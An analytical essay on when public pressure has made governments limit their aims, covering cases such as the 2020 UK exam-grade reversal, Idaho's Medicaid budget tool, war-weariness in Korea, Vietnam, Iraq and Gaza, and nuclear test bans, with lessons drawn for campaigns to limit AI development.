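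On 17 August the UK government gave way and announced, in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, that students would get their teachers' grades, or the algorithm's where those were higher.

The government gave way in four days because almost everything favoured the students. Each student could point to a specific grade from a specific regulator, and university places depended on those grades. Teachers had already submitted their own grades, so an alternative was ready. In giving way, the government had to accept embarrassment, extra university places and a year of unusually high results.

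The higher results didn't last, and three years after the protests the government had returned to its original aim. In *Ofqual's approach to grading exams and assessments in summer 2022*, Saxton set out a two-step return to the pre-pandemic standard, with 2022 grades about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. In August 2023, Ofqual's *Looking ahead to AS, A level, T Level and level 3 VTQ* confirmed that results would be lower than the year before.

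Sceptics can fairly say the government absorbed the pressure here. Still, the protesters did win a limit, though it covered only one emergency. The students of 2020 kept their grades, and the old grading standard returned with exams rather than with the algorithm.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter didn't lead to a pause, although Pi and colleagues credit it with stimulating discussion of regulation and safety audits that year.

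The signatories couldn't name anyone already hurt by a more powerful model, and developers had nothing comparable to the teachers' grades to fall back on. But the two disputes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. The letter is also a poor test of sustained pressure, because signing it didn't commit anyone to strike or boycott.

### A victory that Idaho has yet to carry out

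Students in England got new grades within days, but people who win a more complicated promise may wait far longer, as adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Idaho have found. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for support that lets these adults live at home instead of in an institution. They sued in January 2012, after the state health department had cut their budgets. The department claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them.

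The plaintiffs won in March 2016, when a federal judge found the budget tool so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their right to due process. The department settled and promised a new tool, which both sides hoped would be in use by 2019. The judge later set a deadline of June 2022. The department missed that too, and in March 2025 he held it in civil contempt.

Deliberate stalling explains only part of this. The judge's account, in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), is fairly sympathetic to the department. The department had chosen a replacement tool after a working group that included the claimants' lawyers compared three candidates. The publisher then refused to let the people being assessed see the user's manual. When the judge ruled that they must be able to see it in some circumstances, the publisher stopped working with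 Idaho and the department had to start again.

The judge called the department's claim to have substantially complied "a close call". He ruled against it mainly because the department had earlier chosen to postpone its new tool without asking him for more time. Under the terms of extra federal funding, it would otherwise have had to run the old and new tools side by side. He ordered the department to pay the claimants' lawyers for one year of monitoring.

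A January 2026 briefing, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), described the search for a tool as "back to square one". Legislators had set aside money in 2022 for new services under the settlement, but the plan for those services had lapsed, so the briefing listed the money as a possible saving. A delay that began for understandable reasons could therefore reduce what the claimants had won.

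They do have one protection. Until the new tool is ready, each claimant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, so delay also costs the state money. Anyone negotiating with an AI developer could ask for a similar interim rule, such as a promise not to release a model until the agreed outside test exists. Otherwise, the developer gains from every month the test isn't ready.

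A limit can also weaken after it takes effect. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition. A lawsuit in 2024 accused the police of getting around the ban by having other people run searches for them. In March 2024 the voters themselves loosened the controls by approving a measure that lets the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

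### How much average opinion counts

The best-known evidence that public opinion has little effect on policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study used a database of what voters and interest groups wanted on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, and whether policy followed. After accounting for what economic elites and organised interests wanted, it found that the preferences of the average American had a "near-zero, statistically non-significant impact", as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies*. Business groups had substantial influence of their own, while groups with a mass membership had little or none.

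If they are right, persuading millions more Americans to worry about AI would change little while the industry and the wealthy disagreed.

One reply is that average and rich Americans usually want the same things. If they agreed on, say, 90 proposals out of 100, average voters would usually get their way, if only because the rich wanted the same thing, and the finding would be about who wins the other ten. That is reassuring about American democracy in general, but it helps opponents of AI only if the rich share their worries.

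Critics, including Bashir (2015), also argue that the method understates the influence of average citizens. When two groups' opinions rise and fall together, researchers using a statistical model have trouble telling which group the government listened to and can easily credit the wrong one. Politicians may also drop an idea they expect voters to hate before any pollster asks about it, and that influence never enters the data.

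Gilens and Page's result on mass-membership groups should worry campaigners most. Their result on average voters is less damaging because they measured opinion, not pressure. Answering a survey puts no pressure on anyone, whereas the Tea Party rallies in 2009 changed how people voted a year and a half later. Campaigners who rely on favourable polls should take the study seriously, but it is weaker evidence that sustained opposition fails.

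### What a partial concession leaves behind

The best answer to the sceptics is that, although most concessions leave the aim largely intact, some also leave behind a law, a court ruling or a regulator that later challengers can use. Those challengers then start the next dispute with more leverage.

Police in the German state of Hesse analyse their records with Palantir software. Civil liberties groups challenged the law that allowed this, and in February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (2023) declared the provision unconstitutional. The court let the police continue under tighter conditions until 30 September at the latest, so that legislators could write a new law. It struck down a similar provision in Hamburg entirely in the same judgment, according to *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* by Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the campaign group that brought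 the case.

Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, a supporter of the technology, took the ruling to mean that such analysis was permissible in principle. That same day he announced plans for a law to cover his state's system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Hesse amended its law later that year. So far the states appear to have absorbed the pressure and kept their aims, with the court showing the police how to do lawfully what they already wanted to do.

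But the judges had also set standards, and bidt, a German research institute, notes that they did so assuming the police would use AI. Hesse's law was broad enough to allow this, though the state was using a simpler algorithm. In 2024 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which could now cite the constitutional ruling, filed a complaint arguing that the amended law still protected people too little.

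The campaign for the US Take It Down Act of May 2025 started from an even weaker position. In October 2023, AI-generated nude images of students circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey, and school officials suggested that the pictures had been deleted and the matter was over. The victims, their families, other survivors of deepfake abuse and public interest groups campaigned to change the law. New Jersey made such deepfakes a crime in April 2025, and the federal act followed a month later.

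Frontier developers lose very little from a ban on fake nudes, so the act is poor evidence that they would accept a limit on training. Still, a student who finds such a picture of herself can now go to the police under a state and a federal law that the Westfield students didn't have, so she no longer depends on her school to take it seriously.

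## Whether war-weariness has made governments settle

A government at war has much more to lose by conceding than the British government had in the dispute over exam grades, because it has told its citizens that the aim is worth dying for. Even so, many governments have ended wars with less than they set out to get, and opponents of those wars often claim the credit. Their claim depends on **war-weariness**, the public's declining willingness to endure the war.

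The record of past wars seems at first to support the claim that war-weariness makes governments settle. Bennett and Stam (1998), in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 1990. Early in a war, democracies were more likely to win than their autocratic opponents. After about 18 months the advantage passed to the autocracies, and democracies became far more likely to quit and more willing to accept a draw or a loss. Nakao (2022), in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, shows the same pattern in a simple count of the 33 wars that democracies fought between 1816 and 2007.

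| Length of war | Wins | Draws | Losses | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| 18 months or more | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Compromises and stalemates both count as draws here. Democracies won 77% of the short wars and 43% of the long ones, but the second figure comes from only seven wars, and one more victory would have raised it to 57%.

The pattern could also appear if voters had no influence. Democracies usually plan to win quickly, so when a war runs long, the plan has usually already failed. In Nakao's basic model, a government also learns from failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government starts 70% sure of being the stronger side, and that a season's fighting ends indecisively 60% of the time if it is stronger and 90% of the time if it isn't. After three indecisive seasons, it should be only 41% sure. A government that reasoned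 this way would start looking for a way to end the war even without public protest.

Other explanations concern the armies and the disputes. Nakao cites Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's finding that democratic armies have better leadership, initiative and logistics but lose these advantages as a war drags on. According to *Quick Victories*, democracies seldom have territorial disputes with their neighbours and can therefore choose easier fights. Once the analysis accounts for what was at stake, the type of government no longer predicts who wins. Bennett and Stam had themselves found, in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996), that military and strategic conditions affected how long wars lasted more than the type of government did. These statistics are therefore weak evidence for war-weariness, and the case for it depends on how casualties affect public opinion and how that opinion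 affects leaders.

### How casualties affect support

The political scientist John Mueller examined the first step in 1971, using polls from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Norpoth (2012) calls Mueller's work the classic evidence that casualties corrode support. Janda, in *Mueller*, a page of course notes, reproduces the central result. Each time total American casualties multiplied by ten, support for the war fell by about 15 percentage points. For Vietnam, Mueller's equation is

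support (%) = 121.68 − 15.76 × log₁₀(casualties).

The equation gives 74% support for the war at 1,000 casualties, 59% at 10,000 and 43% at 100,000, counting both dead and wounded. After the first 1,000 casualties, the next 9,000 reduce support about as much as the 90,000 after that.

Mueller suggests that people with doubts give up on a war early, and the remaining supporters are much harder to convert. Once casualties are high, they have to double before support drops another five points, so a government that survives the first collapse in opinion may find later casualties less damaging politically.

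The equation fits the polls closely, but Mueller warned that anything that rose steadily during the wars would also have fitted reasonably well. He preferred the logarithm of casualties because it fitted best and made the two wars look alike, although Americans had died much faster in Korea.

In *Assuming the costs of war* (2007), Adam Berinsky used surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq War and found little sign that people weigh a war's costs against its benefits. The public divided when political leaders did, and gave the government great latitude when leaders agreed. The United States lost about 400,000 people in the Second World War without a collapse in support, which is hard to explain if support generally depends on casualties alone.

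In *Success Matters* (2005), Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler argue that Americans will tolerate deaths in a war if they think it is right and, above all, if they think their side will win. But in a study of the 2004 presidential election, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that voters' choices depended more on whether they thought invading Iraq had been right than on whether they expected success.

The three accounts may all be partly true, since heavy losses can both divide politicians and make victory look unlikely, but they imply different strategies. If Berinsky is right, opponents of a war may achieve more by winning over a few senior senators than by holding another march. If Feaver and colleagues are right, a president can delay pressure to settle by offering a believable plan for victory, even while soldiers continue to die.

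### Why leaders fight on

Falling support ought to make compromise easier as well as more urgent. In Nakao's second model, citizens begin a war optimistic and attached to its aims, so compromising early does a leader serious political damage. As hopes fade, compromise does less damage. War-weariness would then lower the concession cost while raising the disruption cost.

Leaders often fight on despite war-weariness, partly because they fear what will happen to them personally. Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of democracies and of outright dictatorships are both fairly willing to leave a losing war. Leaders of mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say, tend to keep fighting, or "gamble for resurrection". A moderate defeat may already mean prison, exile or death for them, so they risk little more by losing badly.

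Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100, a safe retirement at 40 and prison at 0, and has a one-in-ten chance of turning the war around. If fighting on and losing means prison, then fighting on is worth 10. The leader should settle if that allows a safe retirement, which is worth 40, but should keep fighting if even a modest settlement would lead to prison.

Goemans's account of dictators is hard to reconcile with Bennett and Stam's finding that autocracies are far less likely to quit as time passes. This may be because Bennett and Stam sort states by a democracy score, so some of the regimes Goemans calls mixed probably count as autocracies in their data.

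Sarah Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls leaders culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over midway and are politically connected to a culpable predecessor. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, finds that culpable leaders are considerably more likely than others to be punished at home if they fail to win, which gives them a reason to persist in wars they are unlikely to win. A successor from the opposition can blame the war on a predecessor. *War outcomes and leader tenure*, by Croco and Jessica Weeks, adds that culpability matters only where someone can remove the leader.

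The strategist Fred Iklé argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that the whole political class is an obstacle to settling, because peace on poor terms splits a government into hawks and doves, and anyone who proposes it risks being called a traitor. Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, explains that leaders make settling harder for themselves when, to keep people fighting, they promise victory, describe defeat as a catastrophe and vow never to negotiate. Deaths also make a compromise harder to accept, because citizens expect more in return for greater sacrifice.

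Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace* (2009), which Tuck draws on heavily, argues that a new governing coalition may accept terms that its predecessor refused. On this argument, war-weariness can help end a war indirectly, because a public that fails to change a president's mind may still elect a new president who is willing to settle.

These arguments all concern domestic politics, but peace also requires an enemy willing to make it. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) explains why wars end mainly by what each side learns about the other's strength and by its fear that the other will break the agreement. In each of the five cases below, an explanation of this kind competes with one based on domestic pressure.

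### Korea, 1951–53

The United States entered the Korean War in June 1950 to drive North Korean forces out of the South. After its successful landing at Inchon in September, it expanded its aim to a unified, non-communist Korea and sent troops north. China then intervened and pushed them back. By mid-1951, President Harry Truman was seeking a ceasefire near the old border.

In the Gallup polls in Mueller's data, the share of Americans who did not think the Korean War a mistake had already fallen from 66% in August 1950 to 39% that December. China's entry into the war turned the public against it and also made unifying Korea far harder. Truman would therefore have had good military reasons to settle for the smaller aim even if public support had held, so the polls don't show that the public forced him to give up unification.

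The length of the Korean armistice talks also counts against the idea that war-weariness alone makes governments settle. The talks began in July 1951 and lasted two years, largely because of a dispute over prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all of theirs back, while Truman refused to return any who did not want to go. He kept fighting over this issue even though he and the war were both unpopular and most voters had never heard of the issue in 1950. Nearly half of all American casualties came after the talks had started.

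Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in November 1952 after promising to go to Korea, and the armistice followed in July 1953. The Americans had given up on unifying Korea, which remained divided close to the existing front line, but they secured the right of prisoners to refuse to go home.

Eisenhower fits both Croco's and Stanley's arguments. He had not started the war, and as a Republican general he could accept a draw that Republicans would have attacked Truman for accepting. But Joseph Stalin's death in March 1953 explains the settlement at least as well. Within weeks, China and North Korea began to give way on the prisoners. Stanley treats the change in Moscow as a coalition shift too, and if that is right, American voters did not cause the shift that mattered most. Eisenhower later credited his nuclear threats, although historians doubt that any clear threat reached Beijing. War-weariness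 helped give the United States a president who was free to settle, but it explains little about the terms.

### Vietnam, 1968–73

Lyndon Johnson wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, and by the start of 1968 he had about half a million troops there. At the end of January, communist forces attacked cities across the South in the Tet offensive. They took heavy losses, but the attacks shocked Americans after two years of official optimism. Johnson's generals asked for 206,000 more troops. He sent only a small fraction, and on 31 March he stopped bombing most of North Vietnam, offered talks and announced that he would not run for re-election.

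There is a strong case that domestic pressure helped lead Johnson to accept a ceiling on the American commitment, which his successor never raised much. Earlier that month Eugene McCarthy, an antiwar senator, had won 42% of the vote to Johnson's 49% in the New Hampshire Democratic primary. But Johnson also faced a run on American gold reserves, and senior advisers who had backed the war were telling him that more troops would not win it. Disagreement had spread through the elite as well as the public, as Berinsky would expect.

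Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and began to withdraw troops while handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese army. He hoped to end the war on his own terms by frightening North Vietnam. His staff drew up a plan, known as Duck Hook, to bomb the North heavily and mine its ports if it made no concessions by 1 November. Nixon shelved the plan after the Moratorium of 15 October, a day of marches, vigils and absences from work and school in which perhaps two million Americans took part.

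Nixon wrote in his memoirs that the antiwar controversy had probably destroyed the credibility of his ultimatum to North Vietnam. This is unusually direct evidence from a leader who disliked the protesters, but he also had a motive to blame them for a war that went on for three more years. His secretaries of state and defense had both opposed escalation, and some of the officials planning it doubted that it would force North Vietnam to give in. The protest organisers didn't know about the escalation plan, so they couldn't tell that they had helped to stop it.

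Nixon then worked to reduce the pressure without giving up his aim. On 3 November he appealed on television to the "silent majority" of Americans, and his approval rating rose. He cut draft calls and brought soldiers home, so fewer families had a son at risk. In May 1972, with most of the troops gone and North Vietnam on the attack, he mined the port of Haiphong and bombed the North heavily. Much of what he had shelved in 1969 was now politically possible. The Moratorium had probably helped to delay this escalation by two and a half years, which mattered greatly to the people who would have been bombed, but it had not made Nixon renounce escalation.

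Under the Paris agreement of January 1973, the United States had to withdraw its remaining forces within 60 days, and North Vietnam had to return its American prisoners. North Vietnam had dropped its demand for the removal of South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, and he stayed in office. In exchange, the United States gave up its long-standing demand that North Vietnamese troops leave the South, and well over 100,000 of them stayed. Tuck notes that Nixon kept fighting until he could present the settlement as "peace with honour". About 21,000 Americans died in the war after he took office.

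The 1973 Paris agreement was a settlement, since the United States had the means to go on fighting. Military stalemate explains why it could not get everything it wanted, and North Vietnam's endurance explains much of what it conceded. War-weariness best explains why it could not keep troops in South Vietnam, as it had in South Korea. Opposition to the war also became law in the summer of 1973, when Congress banned further American combat in Indochina. Nixon could then no longer enforce the agreement by bombing, as he had privately promised President Thieu. North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975.

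### Russia, 1917

In the First World War, the Russian government refused to settle and fell. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to defeat Germany and Austria-Hungary and gain territory, including Constantinople, which his allies had promised him. By March 1917 millions of soldiers were dead or wounded and the capital, Petrograd, was short of bread. Crowds filled the streets, the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated.

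The Provisional Government that replaced him did give ground on its aims. In early May Pavel Milyukov, the foreign minister, assured the allies that Russia would honour its commitments to them. Soldiers and workers marched against him and forced him to resign within two weeks. The protests also brought more socialists into the cabinet, which declared itself for a peace without annexations and dropped Constantinople from its war aims.

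The government nonetheless launched an offensive on 1 July. It failed within weeks, and soldiers deserted in large numbers. The Bolsheviks, who promised immediate peace, took power in November.

Russia's ministers had reasons to refuse a separate peace. The country depended on allied loans, and they feared that a Germany free to move its armies would later dictate terms to Russia, the kind of fear Reiter emphasises. They seem to have judged the harm of conceding correctly but badly underestimated the disruption that refusing would bring. Soldiers who refuse to fight have far more leverage than war-weary voters, and Russia's soldiers did not have to wait for an election.

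Opposition to the war contributed to the collapse, but so did hunger, peasants' demands for land and repeated defeats. The peace that followed does not count as a settlement, because Russia had no army left to stop the Germans. When the Bolsheviks hesitated over the German terms, the German army advanced almost unopposed, and in March 1918 Russia signed away Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands.

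Norpoth observes that discontent over a war can turn against the whole regime in fragile societies, but in democracies it is more likely to change who wins elections. In *War and the Fate of Regimes* (1992), Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller looked for violent regime changes of this kind after wars between 1816 and 1975, arguing that governments suffer when their foreign policies fail.

### Iraq, 2003–11

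On 15 February 2003, millions of people marched in hundreds of cities around the world against the planned invasion of Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded five weeks later.

Most of the marchers had no leverage over President George W. Bush. Congress had authorised the use of force the previous October, his party had just gained seats in the midterm elections, and about seven in ten Americans supported the war when it began. In Britain, 139 MPs from Tony Blair's own Labour Party voted against him, but the opposition Conservatives supplied the votes he needed. Opponents did better in Turkey, where the public was overwhelmingly against the war and the United States needed parliament's permission to invade from Turkish soil. A motion to grant it narrowly failed on 1 March. The United States still invaded, but without the kind of northern front it had planned.

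American support for the Iraq war held up for a while. History News Network reported a July 2003 poll in which 58% of Americans wanted troops to stay as long as necessary, even for five years. *Mueller on Iraq* quotes Mueller's finding that support fell steeply at first and then more slowly, as it had in Korea and Vietnam. But Americans turned against the Iraq war after far fewer deaths, so his Vietnam equation would not have predicted the level of support.

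Bush's aim by then was a stable, democratic Iraq that could defend itself. Peter Feaver, who had helped develop the argument about expected success, joined the National Security Council staff in 2005, and that November the White House published a "National Strategy for Victory in Iraq". The strategy did not restore public support for the war, apparently because Americans needed to see some success as well as hear that it was coming.

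In November 2006 Bush's Republicans lost both houses of Congress, largely because of the war. He dismissed his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, but in January he announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops. This decision is a hard case for the view that elections force leaders to settle. Bush was fully culpable in Croco's sense, but he could not run again, so voters could no longer punish him personally. The new Democratic majority controlled funding and passed a bill with a timetable for withdrawal, which Bush vetoed in May 2007. The Democrats lacked the votes to override him and did not want to be accused of abandoning soldiers in the field, so they funded the war without a timetable.

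Eighteen months later Bush accepted a deadline anyway, in a November 2008 agreement with Iraq that required all American forces to leave by the end of 2011. Iraq had the main leverage because the United Nations mandate for the troops was about to expire and the United States needed the Iraqi government's legal consent to keep them there. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki insisted on withdrawal dates. Violence had also fallen by then, which made leaving look less like defeat.

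American opinion did contribute to the withdrawal, through the 2008 presidential election. Barack Obama had opposed the invasion from the start, and his position on Iraq helped him win the Democratic nomination. He completed the withdrawal in December 2011, after talks about keeping some troops there broke down. But Bush had already accepted a legal deadline for leaving, so Obama's election better explains why the United States kept to the limit than why it accepted one.

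A public that turns against one war may not challenge its government's wider aims. Maxey (2025) concludes that growing scepticism about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not undermine Americans' support for an active foreign policy, and that early deference to the president allowed institutional changes that were hard to reverse.

### Israel, 2023–25

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Benjamin Netanyahu's government set out to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to bring the hostages home. Many of the hostages' families came to believe that trying to destroy Hamas endangered the effort to bring the hostages home. They led protests for a hostage deal, even if it meant ending the war, and by 2025 polls regularly showed that most Israelis agreed with them.

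The government kept to its policy after both of the largest waves of protest. On 1 September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated after soldiers found the bodies of six hostages recently shot by their captors. The main trade union federation called a general strike for the next day, but a labour court ended it within hours. Netanyahu kept insisting that Israeli troops stay on Gaza's border with Egypt, one of the obstacles to a deal. On 17 August 2025, days after the security cabinet had approved the capture of Gaza City, the hostages' families organised a day of strikes and another huge rally. The offensive went ahead in September.

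Both of the longer ceasefires followed action from Washington instead. The first began on 19 January 2025, the day before Donald Trump returned to office. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, had joined the outgoing administration's negotiators and pressed Netanyahu to accept terms much like those Joe Biden had announced in May 2024. A far-right party left the Israeli government in protest, and another threatened to leave unless the war resumed after the first stage. Israel resumed its attacks on 18 March, and the party that had left rejoined the government. The deal's collapse fits Stanley's argument, since the governing coalition had never really accepted it.

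The second ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, less than two weeks after Trump presented a twenty-point plan with Netanyahu beside him. Hamas released the last 20 living hostages, and Israel released almost 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and detainees. Israeli troops pulled back but kept about half of Gaza. The plan called on Hamas to disarm, but Hamas still had its weapons when the fighting stopped. The Israeli government therefore accepted a ceasefire without having destroyed Hamas, although Israel still had the military power to continue.

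Trump had more leverage over Netanyahu than the protesters did, because the United States is Israel's largest arms supplier and protects it at the United Nations. He had new reasons to use it. An Israeli air strike in September on Hamas leaders in Qatar, an American ally, had angered him and the Gulf states. Foreign governments increasingly opposed the war, in which Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths. Hamas was weaker, and Qatar, Egypt and Turkey were pressing it to accept a deal.

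The protests may still have influenced the Israeli government through Trump, much as the marchers in Derry had influenced Stormont through London. Families of hostages met Trump and his envoys and appealed to him in public. The plan required Hamas to return every hostage at the start instead of in stages. At a rally in Tel Aviv on 11 October, the crowd cheered Trump's name and booed Netanyahu's.

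The timing supports only this indirect role. Netanyahu refused a similar deal through many months of protest, then accepted one within days of Trump's plan, although his coalition contained the same parties and Israeli opinion had barely changed. The hostages' families kept the issue at the centre of Israeli politics for two years, which made the deal popular and gave Netanyahu some protection from the far right when he signed it. They probably influenced the deal's terms more than its timing.

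## Whether protest has limited technologies that governments wanted

Domestic opponents ought to have a better chance of limiting a technology than of getting their government to end a war on compromise terms, because a government can sometimes limit a technology without the consent it would need from an enemy. European governments restricted genetically modified crops on their own authority, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations the same way. Limits on nuclear weapons also needed the Soviet Union's agreement, so it is harder to tell how much protesters contributed to them.

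### Nuclear testing, 1954–63

The United States tested nuclear weapons to keep its lead over the Soviet Union in designing them. In 1954 its Bravo test in the Pacific released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that fallout harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food.

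Opponents wanted all nuclear testing to stop. According to PeaceVoice, 63% of Americans favoured a ban in polls from 1957 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower was also interested in one. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that accepting a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot, and complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them. His closest advisers proposed a moratorium during the 1956 election campaign, but he never acted on it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* confirms from declassified records.

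In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which made the United States look like the obstacle to a ban. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to study whether violations of a ban could be detected. They concluded that 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The moratorium began on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests before then, and the American total for 1958 reached 77, more than in the previous four years combined.

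The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

The yearly counts in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), excluding joint tests with Britain, show how the treaty affected American testing.

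| Period | US tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 188 | 24 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–63 | 149 | 50 |
| 1964–70 | 314 | 45 |

The United States carried out 343 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963, 132 of them underground, and 683 afterwards, all underground. The later tests went on at nearly twice the pace of the 1950s. The treaty still protected many people from fallout. A 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The three signatories released very little more fallout after the treaty, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere.

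The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the strongest claim for the protesters. *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave, reports that he called public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons, and credited it with the moratorium and the treaty. Waging Nonviolence (2017) published a similar account, in which the Eisenhower administration had no plans to stop testing until protest left it little choice.

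Eisenhower's remark from 1954 complicates that account, because he was considering a moratorium years before he had little choice but to accept one. But the idea appealed to him because it could improve America's reputation, which fallout had done much to damage. The Soviet government chose the timing of its 1958 announcement, but the announcement embarrassed Washington because so many people already wanted the tests to stop. The moratorium is therefore fairly good evidence that public alarm can bring about a temporary halt, though in this case the alarm was worldwide and a rival exploited it.

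Protest explains less of the 1963 treaty. President John F. Kennedy wanted a ban largely to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. He warned that March that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that West Germany would get them, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. They failed to agree on a complete ban because detecting underground tests would have required foreign inspectors. Kennedy would consider as few as five or six inspections a year, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Fallout, which had caused most of the alarm, came from the tests that the military could most easily give up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, accepted it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests.

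Protesters eventually helped stop underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the largest Soviet test site. Charlie Harrison reports in *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) that a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov began protesting in 1989 and forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. This agrees with the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which lists seven Soviet tests in 1989, down from 16 in 1988, and one in 1990. The site closed in 1991. The Soviet Union was losing control of its republics by then, so the protesters were opposing a much weaker government than the one that signed the treaty in 1963.

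### The Freeze campaign and the missiles in Europe

In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. They were responding to the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles, and they offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Ronald Reagan, who became US president in 1981, also began a large build-up of long-range nuclear weapons.

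European protesters wanted their governments to refuse the missiles. Their rallies in 1981 and 1983 were the largest in postwar European history, according to Bunk's article *The Peace Movement Won the INF Treaty*. In the United States, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which grew out of a proposal by the researcher Randall Forsberg, instead asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner records in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

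Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser in 1983, later told Wittner that administration officials had thought the campaign might endanger Reagan's re-election in 1984 and congressional support for the weapons programme. They organised a group from several departments to speak against the campaign around the country.

Wittner and Harrison both say that Reagan's rhetoric changed dramatically. In April 1982, shortly after two senators had announced a freeze resolution, he declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters that he was with them. Harrison presents this as a turn away from Reagan's earlier claim that the Soviets had manipulated the movement, but by Wittner's dates Reagan made that claim later, in October and November 1982. His warm words were therefore at first closer to absorbing the protest than to changing policy.

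By the end of 1984 the protesters appeared to have lost. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected one. Voters in West Germany and Britain elected governments that supported the missiles, and the first missiles arrived in both countries in November 1983. Reagan, who never negotiated a freeze, won a second term, and the movement faded.

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846, including every missile that the Europeans had marched against. Both sides kept their much larger arsenals of long-range weapons. The United States carried out 14 nuclear tests in 1987 and did not stop testing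 until 1992.

It is debatable whether the INF Treaty left the American aim unmet. NATO had wanted the new missiles to counter the SS-20s, which the treaty removed. Reagan had proposed this exchange, known as the zero option, in November 1981. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms control negotiator who responded to Wittner's talk at the Wilson Center, said that the administration had expected the Soviets to refuse and that the offer was a ploy to win public support for deploying the missiles.

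If Riveles is right, Reagan's officials made an insincere offer because of the protests, and Gorbachev made them honour it. Decision-makers under pressure often propose things they expect never to have to do. Such a proposal can become a real limit when another party can accept it, because rejecting one's own terms is embarrassing.

Supporters of the deployment argue instead that the missiles gave the Soviets a reason to bargain, and that the SS-20s would have stayed if the protesters had won in 1983. The freeze would indeed have left the already deployed SS-20s in place. This is a strong objection to the movement's policy, but it doesn't show that the movement had no effect. A government could have used the missiles as a bargaining chip and still have needed public demand for arms control before it would trade them away.

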